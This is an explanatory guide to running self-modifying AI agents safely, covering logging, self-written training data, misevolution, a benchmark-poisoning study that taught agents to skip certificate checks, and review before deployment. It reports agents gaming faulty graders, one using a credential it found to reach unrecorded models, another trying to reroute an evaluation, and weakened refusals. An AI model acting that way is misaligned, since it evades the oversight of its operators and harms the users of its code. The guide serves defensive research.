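An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. It should be kept on the host or on another computer, in a folder that no sandbox can write to. On most Linux systems, the administrator can run `chattr +a` on a log file so that programs can only add to the end of it. The controller should run under an ordinary account, so that a bug in it can't remove this protection.

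Experimenters can also make later changes detectable with a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data that changes completely if the data changes. Each log entry gets a code calculated from its own text and the code before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

Anyone who alters entry 20 would have to recalculate every code from there on. If the experimenter saves the latest code somewhere else each day, the recalculated chain won't match the saved code. The method shows whether anyone has changed an entry since the controller wrote it, but not whether the entry was true when written.

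In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues logged all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and test results, and published the logs. A useful record of each generation also contains:

- the parent, and the exact code of the new version, even if the system discards it
- the names and versions of the model, the container image and the grader
- the grader's raw output as well as the final score
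- the time taken, the cost, and any limit that stopped the run
- every change that a person made to the controller or the task.

Storing raw output saves work when a grader turns out to be wrong. The Infinity Machine keeps this output and recalculates the score from it each time, so a corrected scoring range also applies to old results. Otherwise, a mistake in the chip task would have meant repeating evaluations that take 10 to 12 minutes each.

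The relay is a good place to record model calls because the agent can't edit it. But it receives only what the scaffold sends. If a modified scaffold runs one command and reports a different one to the model, the relay's log will contain the false version. An ordinary container shares the host's kernel, so the host's audit system can supply the missing information by recording each program that starts. It can't do this for programs inside a virtual machine, so the experimenter has to rely on network records and the files that come out.

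Agents can also keep their own records. One Hyperagents version wrote a program to track its scores across generations, which helped it plan. The controller should treat such records as part of the agent's memory and never take scores from them.

### Reading the agents' notebooks

Each agent in the Infinity Machine hands in a notebook describing what it tried. In two of the four gaming incidents, an agent had described the exploit before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. When asked what a reviewer might object to, the agents with the one-parameter network answered that the fixed constants could look like hidden parameters. In the planet search, an agent wrote in its notebook that extra credit would come from the kinds of finding that had no limit. The agents seem to have treated the grader's rules as the task, so they had no reason to hide how they used them.

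In the notebooks, two agents also reported that the practice grader Ganesan had supplied for one task crashed, and another noted that two of his test files for that task were identical.

Reading the notebooks takes little effort, and a standard question about possible objections makes it more useful. But it is not a dependable check. Ganesan reports no such admission in the other two incidents, and even a notebook written honestly can be out of date. One still listed a result of 11 after the agent had reached 10. Experimenters should also keep the notebooks out of the scoring. If admitting a shortcut lowers a version's score, the search will favour versions that take the shortcut and don't mention it.

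Reading all 104 notebooks would take about 17 hours, assuming ten minutes each. Reading only those from the 39 runs that appeared to improve on their starting point would take six and a half hours and would cover every run in which a faulty grader had produced a gain.

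## Agents that write their own training data

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Infinity Machine changed the code or text around a model without changing its weights. Other agents write examples that a training program uses to update the model's weights. The precautions for running code still apply to these agents but do not control what the model learns.

### One round of the loop

Each round has four steps:

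1. The current model writes candidate examples, such as questions with answers, programming tasks, or notes on a document.
2. A filter keeps some of them. It may run code, compare answers, or measure whether an example improves a test score.
3. A training program adjusts the weights. It may use reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples that the filter kept.
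4. The new model writes the next batch.

Each round produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. If a mistake gets past the filter, it can affect both that checkpoint and the examples that later checkpoints learn from.

An agent could in principle write the training program as well. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a "self-edit" could be any code, although experiments so far mostly restrict it to training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. Keeping this restriction is safer because agent-written code then stays off the training computer, which needs direct access to graphics cards and usually holds the only copy of the weights.

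### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write useful training data for itself. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on those statements, and the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL tries five sets of statements for each passage and keeps the set that produces the best answers. It then trains the original model to write more statements like those.

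The method uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. Even so, testing one set of statements takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages needs 250 such tests, which take two to three hours if run one after another.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and passages from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions.

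| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own statements, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and SEAL's statements, after two rounds | 47.0% |

In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose how to vary the examples in visual puzzles and which training settings to use. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it learned to choose. But this test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected ones that the model could solve with the right settings.

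SEAL's filter checks whether the statements help the model answer the questions, but not whether they are true, so a false statement about something the questions don't cover can get through. The filter also needs people to write the questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions, which would let the method use ordinary documents but would also put the grader under the agent's control.

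As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually declined, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same process could weaken a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, since that habit is also stored in the weights.

### Absolute Zero

Programming tasks are useful here because a computer can work out the right answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both set programming tasks and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives a given output, or write a program that matches several input-output examples.

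The model earns a reward for correct solutions and another for setting tasks of suitable difficulty. If the model solves a task in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for setting it is

1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

A task earns 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and nothing if the model always or never solves it. The model therefore earns the most by setting tasks it can only just solve.

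Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. It raised the average score of the 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics. The model's overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model, which had trained on problems that people selected. These are 2025 results for small models. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the underlying model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

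A task was used for training only if its program ran without an error, avoided a list of risky Python packages, and gave the same output twice. The list includes `shutil`, which can delete folders, but it can't replace a sandbox because a Python program can overwrite a file without importing any package. Running a program twice also misses some programs whose output varies. A program that gives one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time passes this check with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

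Python's checks also don't cover the reasoning the model writes before its answer. A version trained from Llama 3.1 8B wrote in one response that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several instances of worrying reasoning from that model. One strange passage is weak evidence about what a model would do, and Zhao and colleagues do not show that the training caused it. But when the final answer is correct, this kind of training reinforces the whole response, including any remarks like this. They say that they did not address how to manage a self-improving system safely, and that such systems still need oversight.

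### What a container does not restrict

People can't review a change to a model's weights line by line as they can a change to code, so they can only read the training data and test the retrained model.

A container does not control what an agent writes into its own training data. Suppose an agent without network access finds a customer's address in an old log and copies it into a training example. A firewall would not detect this, because nothing has left the container. Training then stores the address in the model's weights, which the experimenter deliberately copies out of the container. Anyone who later uses the model may be able to extract the address by prompting it.

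Deleting the example after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The reliable remedy is to restore the weights saved before that training and retrain without the example.

### How a 2% error grows

Whether a filter that is right 98% of the time is good enough depends on what happens to the other 2%. In each of the invented cases below, 2% of the examples in the first round are wrong, and the model repeats mistakes at the same rate as they appear in its training data.

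- **Mistakes accumulate.** In every round, 2% of the otherwise correct examples contain a new mistake, and the filter passes both new and inherited ones. After *n* rounds, the share of wrong examples is 1 − 0.98^*n*.
- **The filter catches some.** New mistakes appear at the same rate, but a better filter removes half of the inherited ones in each round.
- **The filter prefers mistakes.** No new mistakes appear after the first round, but a wrong example is 1.5 times as likely to pass as a correct one, perhaps because the filter favours short, confident answers.

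| Round | Mistakes accumulate | The filter catches some | The filter prefers mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.0% | 44.0% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 4.0% | 97.8% |

Real models copy mistakes less exactly than this, and may average out random ones and exaggerate systematic ones. But the table suggests that the initial error rate matters less than whether anything removes old mistakes and whether the filter happens to reward them. Mixing a fixed set of human-checked examples into every round also helps, because it dilutes the inherited mistakes.

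### Misevolution

Damage can also build up when the individual examples look harmless. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define "misevolution" as self-improvement that changes an agent in unintended and harmful ways. They compared published models from Absolute Zero and two other self-training systems with the models each started from. The tests included 400 harmful requests, 160 requests for malware, and simulated jobs in which an agent could take unsafe actions.

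Every model that had trained on its own data scored lower on safety than it had before the training. The researchers also ran Absolute Zero's training themselves for 200 steps, tested the model every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. SEAgent is an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Before it trained on tasks of increasing difficulty, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake login pages. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the pages.

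The decline occurred even when the self-written data contained nothing openly harmful, so searching the data for dangerous content would not have prevented it. A round of extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

These before-and-after comparisons don't show that self-written data does more harm than other data. Earlier research found that fine-tuning on harmless human-written examples can also weaken refusals, and several of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have had little training in refusing requests. A model that has been through this training still needs new safety tests, because its developer's original results no longer apply.

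Shao and colleagues found larger effects in agents that wrote notes for themselves while their weights stayed fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on 50 SWE-bench problems for three rounds and summarised what it had learned. It refused 99.4% of malware requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. Telling the model to treat the notes as reference material raised the rate to 66.9%. Part of the drop may come from the prompt, since the version with notes also told the model to use them to complete its task, while the original prompt had no similar encouragement.

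Notes can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved acceptably until about the sixtieth, when it began offering refunds regardless of what customers asked. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Testing the agent only after 50 and 100 conversations would have revealed the problem about 40 conversations late.

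Reviewing code doesn't always help either. An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that makes three attempts and picks the best, which most reviewers would approve. With this workflow, the agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which favored detailed malware over harmless imitations.

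### An offline data run in RSIGym

Self-written data can also fail simply by not improving anything. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which a research agent tries to improve a target model. The agent works in a small container without graphics cards and sends requests to separate services that train, run and score the model. The platform keeps the credentials for the companies behind those services, and each service checks the agent's permissions and budget before doing any work.

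In one run, the research agent, Claude Opus 5, trained another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, rather than itself. The agent could change only the training data, and its goal was to raise the other model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves on a command line. The agent's container had no public network access, and its extra sandboxes could reach only the platform's services and package mirrors. The only outside help came from Claude Opus 5 itself, through a service that recorded each request.

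Early in the run, the agent tried to route an evaluation through its own server, which would have recorded the incoming requests, but the network rules blocked it. Meng and colleagues don't explain the attempt. The recording could have helped fix a formatting problem, but it could also have carried test tasks into the training data.

The agent then wrote practice tasks and collected about 2,600 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of attempts at a task. It trained nine checkpoints. As the training set grew from 45 to 1,691 records, the checkpoints it tested solved only three to five of the 89 tasks.

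The agent eventually found that the format of its data was the cause. The target model normally writes its reasoning in a separate channel from its reply. The agent had merged the two, so the checkpoints had learned not to reason, and adding more records in the same format reinforced this. The agent then trained a new checkpoint on 690 of the target model's own trajectories, with the reasoning kept separate. This checkpoint solved nine of the 89 tasks, and the agent submitted it.

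In the official evaluation, which gave each task three attempts, that checkpoint succeeded in 21 of 267 attempts (7.87%). The untrained model had succeeded in 28 (10.49%). The difference is small enough to be chance, but training clearly produced no large gain. The run took 11 hours 29 minutes and cost $468.99.

Isolation does not seem to have caused the failure, because a similar run with network access also ended slightly below the starting score, with five fewer successes. Self-made data can still be useful. In another RSIGym run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained the same target on 227 trajectories, and the target's score on a small set of software tasks rose from 0.344 to 0.600 with the same scaffold. Each of these is a single run, so they can't establish how often such outcomes occur.

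The submitted checkpoint passed all three of the platform's audits, which covered overlap between training data and test tasks, the origin of the weights, and the agent's conduct. None of these audits tests whether the data teaches anything useful. An experimenter could check for that problem by training on the first 45 records and reading a few complete responses before generating a thousand more.

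### Checking the data before training

Every program the agent writes should run in a fresh sandbox without a network connection. The hardened container command works if the workspace is read-only and the controller sets a time limit. In a shared sandbox, one program could leave behind a file that changes the next program's output, and the agent would then train on a wrong output as if it were correct. Repeat runs of the same program need separate sandboxes for the same reason.

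At Absolute Zero's batch size, 200 training steps would produce about 38,000 proposed tasks. If each task runs twice and each run needs a container that takes one second to start, this adds 21 hours of startup time when the tasks run in sequence and about one hour when 20 run at once.

The controller should store new examples in a holding area that the training program can't read. Only the controller moves them into the training set, and the agent can't write there. It should record where each example came from, for instance like this:

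```
{"id": "r07-01342",
 "round": 7,
 "written_by": "checkpoint-06",
 "sources": ["docs/scheduling.txt", "r05-00871"],
 "filter": "filter-v3",
 "checks": {"runs": true, "same_output_twice": true,
            "test_overlap": false, "secret_found": false},
 "status": "held"}
```

This example came from the sixth checkpoint, which had read one document and one earlier example. If `r05-00871` later proves faulty, the experimenter can find everything that descends from it. Without such records, they might have to throw away every round since the fifth.

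The controller should fill in the record itself, because an agent may leave out a source or use one that nobody approved. In a different RSIGym run, Claude Opus 5 found a credential in its container and used it to call about 14 models outside the recorded service. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests. The requests cost only about six cents, but any training data from those models would have had no record of its origin.

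Private and secret text should stay out of the agent's sandbox from the start, since removing it later is harder. A search can find keys with a recognisable format, and names and addresses from a list, but it will miss a paragraph that describes somebody without naming them. Shao and colleagues recommend automatically removing personal details and keeping only the data the experiment needs. Raw logs require particular care because they often contain file paths, user names and error messages that repeat a password.

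The controller also has to look for hidden test data. Meng and colleagues search for any 13 consecutive units of text that a training example shares with a test task. This finds copies but misses paraphrases, translations, and the same puzzle with different numbers.

Reading a random sample finds common faults that no program checks for. A sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad example if 2% of the examples are bad, but only a 14% chance if one in a thousand is bad. A reviewer should therefore also read examples that the filter scored unusually high and those from any new source.

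### Testing each checkpoint

A new checkpoint should pass a set of tests before it writes more data or runs with wider access. The test questions and settings have to stay the same from round to round, and neither the agent nor the training program should have access to them. The tests also have to run with the agent's current notes and scaffold, since both can change how the same weights behave.

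| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of harmful requests | Weaker refusals | Other wordings and languages, or a request spread over several messages |
| Jobs in a sandbox with planted hazards | Unsafe actions by an agent that answers questions well | Hazards that nobody thought to plant |
| Tasks that earlier versions could do | Forgetting | Skills that nobody listed |
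| Prompts that try to draw out planted nonsense phrases | Memorised training text | Text that appears only after a different prompt |
| Full responses to ordinary tasks, read by a person | Missing reasoning, strange aims, broken formats | Rare behaviour |

*STABLE*, a code project that builds on SEAL, requires each update to pass certain tests. These can limit how many exactly correct answers the model loses, how much less certain it becomes about them, and how far its predictions shift. These limits are meant to prevent forgetting, so an experimenter would have to add separate tests for refusals and unsafe actions.

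The controller should compare each checkpoint with the original model as well as with the previous one. Suppose a rule allows the refusal rate to fall by one percentage point per round. A model that starts at 95% could then drop to 75% in 20 rounds without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum, such as 93%, would stop the decline much earlier.

A small test set can make a model look better or worse than it is. In RSIGym, Qwen3.8-27B trained a version of itself and compared candidates on six tasks. The best candidate scored 0.7500, and the original scored 0.5816. On all 37 tasks in the official evaluation, that candidate scored 0.5626 and the original 0.5666. A safety test with six questions would be just as unreliable, and relying on it would be more dangerous.

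Even a large test can miss problems outside the situations it covers. A test made up of malware requests, for example, would not reveal the customer-service agent's refund habit. A model may also behave badly only after a particular phrase or at the end of a very long job, or it may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Many safety tests use another language model as the judge, which also makes mistakes. Keeping the fixed tests allows comparison between rounds, and adding some new ones each round helps because a model can improve on familiar questions while getting worse on others.

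If a checkpoint fails, the experimenter needs the earlier weights. The original model should be kept in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, along with each accepted checkpoint and the exact data that produced it. With LoRA this takes little space, because each version can be a small file of additions to the same original weights, as long as nobody has merged them into those weights.

Keeping old weights also makes sense for performance. In eight of ten comparisons from RSIGym's main runs, the checkpoint with more training did worse than the one with less or none.

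Examples written by the failed checkpoint may still be in the holding area or the training set after the weights are restored, and the next model would learn from them. The controller should use the origin records to remove those examples, and everything derived from them, before training starts again.

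## Using the evolved agent outside the container

Most experiments with self-modifying agents aim to produce an artefact, such as code or weights, that is useful elsewhere. *Mendel Gödel Machine*, for example, evolved a scaffold with a small Qwen model and then connected it to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on the Polyglot programming benchmark.

A container restricts an agent only while the agent runs inside it, so a run can produce a harmful agent even if the container never fails. Once someone installs the evolved agent outside the container, it has whatever access that person gives it, and other people may run the programs it writes. It might contain a deletion routine that found nothing to delete in the container, or it might have learned to write insecure code. Insecure code is harder to notice than a deletion routine because it usually works, and the harm falls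 on the software's users, perhaps months later.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers have known about a similar problem for decades. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described tampering with a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that let him log in as any user.

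Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found this trick, so Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes when compiling it. He compiled this version once and then deleted the changes from the source, but the infected compiler still inserted them into every new compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

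Roesner and Kohno asked whether a self-modifying coding agent could pass on a fault in the same way, since it writes both ordinary programs and its own successor. They imagined an attacker who controls only the benchmark, not the agent or its model, for instance by publishing a set of programming tasks that an experimenter later downloads.

### A benchmark that teaches a bad habit

When a program opens a web page over HTTPS, it normally checks the site's certificate, which proves the site's identity. A program that skips the check will also accept an impostor, so anyone who controls the network in between can read or change the data. Skipping the check is reasonable in a few cases, such as connecting to an internal test server that issued its own certificate.

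Roesner and Kohno prepared five small Python tasks that asked for code to fetch a web page. In the poisoned version, every test server had a self-signed certificate, so only code that skipped the certificate check could pass. The task descriptions did not mention this. The clean version was identical except that the servers had trusted certificates.

After several generations on one of the two versions, the evolved agents solved ten neutral tasks, three times each. The tasks used ordinary public websites with valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to skip the certificate check. The measure was how many of the 30 solutions skipped it anyway.

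The study covered three systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which diagnoses a failure and edits its own code, wrote new tools for itself. Hyperagents and SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) mainly rewrote the instructions that their coding agents follow.

| System | Model | Insecure solutions after the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
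| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not tested |

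In every run that produced insecure solutions, the agent responsible was also the one that a user would normally have installed.

The instructions behind these results could look harmless. In SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that code should offer a way to turn the check off "when needed". The same model then turned it off in all 30 neutral solutions. Affected agents also skipped the check in tasks where the web connection was a minor detail, such as installing a package or fetching a user's profile picture. Both Hyperagents versions skipped it in every such attempt, and every affected agent skipped it in at least 10 of 15 attempts.

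An agent could probably learn this habit from a benchmark that wasn't designed to teach it. For example, a company might build its test suite around internal servers with self-issued certificates, and an agent that evolved on those tests would face the same pressure.

### Where the attack failed

The attack failed against the published Darwin Gödel Machine. The system's diagnosis prompt asks for improvements to general coding ability and discourages fixes for particular tasks, and in preliminary runs the system never proposed a tool that would write insecure code. Roesner and Kohno got their results only after they rewrote the prompt to encourage tools that generate reusable code, a change the attacker in their scenario could not have made. They believe the original prompt prevented the attack by accident, because its developers wrote it to stop agents from tailoring themselves to the benchmark.

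In one run, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that skipped the check by default, but never used the tool on the neutral tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the check on by default in the tools it built for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but not under SICA or Hyperagents. A model's good record in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour in another. The study can't identify which feature of the scaffolds made the difference, because the models varied along with the scaffolds.

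Some faults spread less easily than others. A hidden command that returned every stored record appeared in 12 of 30 solutions from one Darwin Gödel Machine run, but it never spread to SICA or Hyperagents. A fault that skipped the signature check on signed data spread to all three systems, appearing in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions.

The study ran each condition only once or twice, so it can show that this kind of contamination is possible but not how common it would be. Every task in the poisoned benchmark also pushed towards the same fault, whereas a real attacker would more likely hide a few bad tasks in a large benchmark. Nobody yet knows whether such a weak signal would have any effect.

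### Removing the fault afterwards

Roesner and Kohno tested whether further evolution on good tasks can repair an agent affected by a bad benchmark. They let one affected agent from each system evolve for another four to ten generations on different benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure solutions out of 30 afterwards.

| Further evolution on | Darwin Gödel Machine with a changed prompt | SICA with Qwen3.5-397B | Hyperagents |
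|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks, for comparison | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tasks made no difference because code that skips the check also passes them. The general security benchmark included a task that penalised the fault, but the task description didn't mention HTTPS or give a web address starting with "https". Without that cue, the agents wrote secure code about half the time by chance, so there was little pressure to remove the bad instruction.

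The targeted tests worked much better, but they required knowing what the fault was. Only the Hyperagents version deleted the bad instruction. SICA's version rewrote it so that it applied only to self-issued certificates. The Darwin Gödel Machine's version added a second, secure tool but kept the insecure one and still sometimes used it.

*EVOMAL* (2026) reports similar persistence in coding agents that write "skills", reusable procedures for later tasks. After reading a harmful skill that an attacker had planted, the agents wrote harmful skills of their own, which remained after the planted one was gone. Going back to a version from before the agent's first contact with the suspect material is therefore safer than trying to repair a later one. Operators can use the controller's lineage records to find that version.

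### Automated reviewers

SICA sends every proposed change to three language-model reviewers with different instructions, but none of them stopped the insecure behaviour. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed making it "universal and unconditional", and their objections were about complexity and testing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent proposing changes noticed the problem, called it a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softer wording. The reviewers only asked for simpler guidance, and the insecure instruction remained.

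Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto anything that raised a security problem. In the first generation, it approved the change, reasoning that the insecure code was meant only for test environments, and half of the neutral solutions were insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all of the neutral solutions were secure. A dedicated reviewer can evidently help, but the benchmark's demands could still lead this one to approve insecure code. The researchers suggest giving the reviewer a veto that the software enforces regardless of the score.

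Other tasks used function names that hint at security. Agents that had learned to skip signature checks wrote secure code for `authenticate_user` and `verify_request`, but a Hyperagents version still skipped the certificate check in `secure_fetch`.

Safety tools that an agent has evolved still need an outside check. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that protective tools written by agents contained hidden vulnerabilities even when the agents had optimised them for safety, and argues for independent auditing.

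### Learning to write safer code

The same kind of learning can make an agent's code more secure if good security tests guide it. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) studied three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same small open model. When shown a failing security test, the agents repaired 85.7% of the vulnerabilities. In a new session, however, they made the same type of mistake about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

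PRECEPT gives each agent a library of written principles that it reads before every task. The library starts with published advice on secure coding, which is often too general to apply. After a failure, PRECEPT makes the relevant principle more precise by stating which kind of code it covers, what to check, and what the code must still allow. It tests each revision in fresh runs and rejects the revision if the agent's share of working code is clearly more than three percentage points lower than without a library.

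| Measure | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of mistake in a new session after a repair | 26.7% | 11.5% |
| Share of working code that is secure, small tasks | 79.7–81.9% | 97.1–98.5% |
| Code that both works and is secure, small tasks | 36.9–41.7% | 47.8–50.6% |
| Share of working code that is secure, whole projects | 13.5% | 13.0% |

The gains on small tasks were large, and the agents produced working code at least as often as before. When the agents added features to existing software projects, the library made no measurable difference. Many of those tasks required knowledge of how the project enforces security, and the agents often wrote their code long after they had last opened the library. In a third of the tasks that Guo and colleagues examined more closely, the agents never opened the library's documents.

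A learned principle can also cause new errors. One about filling in text templates led Codex to produce `Hello, {Alice}!` instead of `Hello, Alice!` in an unrelated group of tasks. The code was still secure when it worked, but it worked less often.

PRECEPT assumes that the tests are trustworthy, so it would not protect an experimenter from a poisoned benchmark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that someone could get a harmful principle accepted by contributing tests that reward insecure code. They propose requiring improvements on tasks from several contributors, but have not tested this defence. In both studies, the agents' habits depended on the tests, so choosing the tests is a safety decision.

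### Choosing a benchmark before the run

An experimenter who plans to use an evolved agent outside the container should get the benchmark from its original maintainers before the first generation, because an attacker could distribute an altered copy under a familiar name. Recording a hash of the files lets the experimenter check later which version the agents used.

A trusted source can still contain bad tests. The experimenter can look for them efficiently by running the original agent once and reading the tasks it fails even though its code looks correct. These tasks will push the search to change the agent's habits. In the poisoned benchmark, the experimenter would have seen secure code failing because of a certificate. The experimenter should fix or remove any test that requires something a careful programmer would refuse to do in a real project.

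### Comparing the result with the last approved version

After the run, the controller copies the chosen version into a folder called `candidate`, next to a folder called `approved` that contains the last version a person accepted. On Linux, three commands prepare the review without running anything from either folder:

```
find candidate -type l -o -name '*.pyc' -o -name '.*'
diff -ruN --no-dereference approved candidate > changes.diff
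grep -anP '[^\x00-\x7F]' changes.diff
```

The first command lists symbolic links (files that point to other files), compiled Python files, and hidden files and folders. Compiled files are risky because Python may run one instead of the readable source beside it, so they could hide code that the source doesn't show, as in a small-scale version of Thompson's trick. The experimenter should delete the compiled files and any hidden folder the agent doesn't need.

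The second command writes every difference to one text file, including the full text of new files. The option `--no-dereference` stops the command from following a link out of the folder and copying a private host file into the comparison. The third command lists lines that contain characters outside the basic English set. Some of these characters are invisible or change the order in which text appears on screen.

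Reviewers should compare the candidate with the last approved version rather than with its parent, because small edits add up over many generations. The developers of VS Code, a code editor, also advise users to inspect new files that version control doesn't yet track, and to check the test output instead of relying on the agent's statement that a task is finished.

A person then reads the differences, looking for any text that weakens a check, widens access, or tells the agent what to do in tests. Prompts and notes need as much attention as code, since the fault in SICA and Hyperagents was a few lines of written instructions. Retrained weights can't be compared this way and have to pass the tests for new checkpoints.

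There may be too many differences between the evolved agent and the approved version to review properly. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, reviewing 5,000 changed lines would take about 17 hours. If so, the experimenter can take useful ideas from the evolved agent and write them into the approved version by hand. A programmer could write some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits, such as its better file editor, in an afternoon.

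### Security tests that the agent never saw

A reviewer can't always predict how a model will apply an instruction, as the phrase "when needed" showed. The candidate should therefore also solve ordinary programming tasks not used during the search, while a person or program checks its solutions for insecure code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, states that evidence of capability is not evidence of safety, so the high benchmark score that got the candidate selected can't replace this check.

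The original agent should solve the same tasks for comparison, because a model may write some insecure code even without evolution. Both agents should use the model that the evolved agent will have in practice. The tasks' wording also needs to vary, since affected agents in the study often behaved well when a task didn't mention HTTPS.

The number of solutions limits what the tests can find. If an agent writes insecure code in 10% of cases and the cases are independent, 30 solutions have a 96% chance of including at least one example. At a rate of 1%, the chance is only 26%. Automatic scanners make it practical to check larger samples, and Roesner and Kohno expect that existing scanners would easily detect the missing certificate check. Scanners may miss subtler faults.

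The experimenter should not return a failed candidate to the search along with its test results, because later versions could then adapt to the tests. If the results do guide further evolution, the next candidate needs new tests.

### Rebuilding from approved source

The experimenter should not export the container in which the agent evolved, because it may contain altered packages, compiled files or leftover settings that no reviewer has read. It is cleaner to start from a base image that the agent has never changed, copy in only the source files that passed the review, and install packages from an approved list. The experimenter should also run the security tests on this installed version.

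The tools used for the rebuild can also compromise the agent, as Thompson's compiler demonstrates. An evolved agent should not write its own build script or carry out the rebuild. A clean rebuild removes anything hidden outside the source, but it reproduces any fault in the source. It would not have removed the bad instructions from SICA or Hyperagents, so it can't replace the review and the tests.

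### Limited first use and rollback

The new version should do its first real work in a sandbox, on a copy of a project where mistakes would do little harm. It needs no credentials for publishing or deploying software, because a person can review its changes and release them. The old version remains the default for everything else.

The experimenter can then widen the new version's access gradually. Fifty reviewed changes without a security fault are encouraging, but the true fault rate could still be about 6%. If the experimenter connects the scaffold to a different model, the trial starts over, because the scaffold may behave differently with that model.

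Going back to the old version of the agent is easy if the experimenter has kept it, along with its container image and settings. Code the new version has already written is a bigger problem, because it remains in every project that accepted it.

It therefore helps to record which version of the agent wrote each change. In Git, the person or program that accepts a change can add a label, and a later search finds everything with that label:

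```
git commit --trailer "Agent-Version: gen-042"
git log --all --grep="Agent-Version: gen-042"
```

If someone finds a fault, the experimenter can review the changes the agent made outside the container first and warn anyone who uses the affected software. Roesner and Kohno knew of no production code written by the systems they studied, so they informed only the systems' developers.

### Opening the agent's folder in an editor

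A person might accidentally run an agent's code while reviewing it. Modern code editors read settings from the project folder, and some of those settings name programs to run. An agent can write these settings. If the reviewer opens the folder on the host, the editor could run the agent's code with the reviewer's access to files and accounts.

Editors have a safeguard against this. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, the editor opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits several features until the user declares the folder trusted:

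| Feature | Why it could run the agent's code |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The project folder defines them, and they can start scripts |
| Project settings | They can replace a code-checking tool with another program |
| Terminal | Some command lines automatically run files they find in the folder |
| Debugging | Starting it can run programs from the project |
| Extensions | Some act on paths and commands in the project's settings |
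| AI agents | They may follow instructions hidden in the files |

The Zed editor has a similar mode, described in *worktree trust*, that ignores a project's settings, tasks and debugging instructions. The reviewer can still read and edit text in Restricted Mode, so there is little reason to trust an agent's folder just to inspect it.

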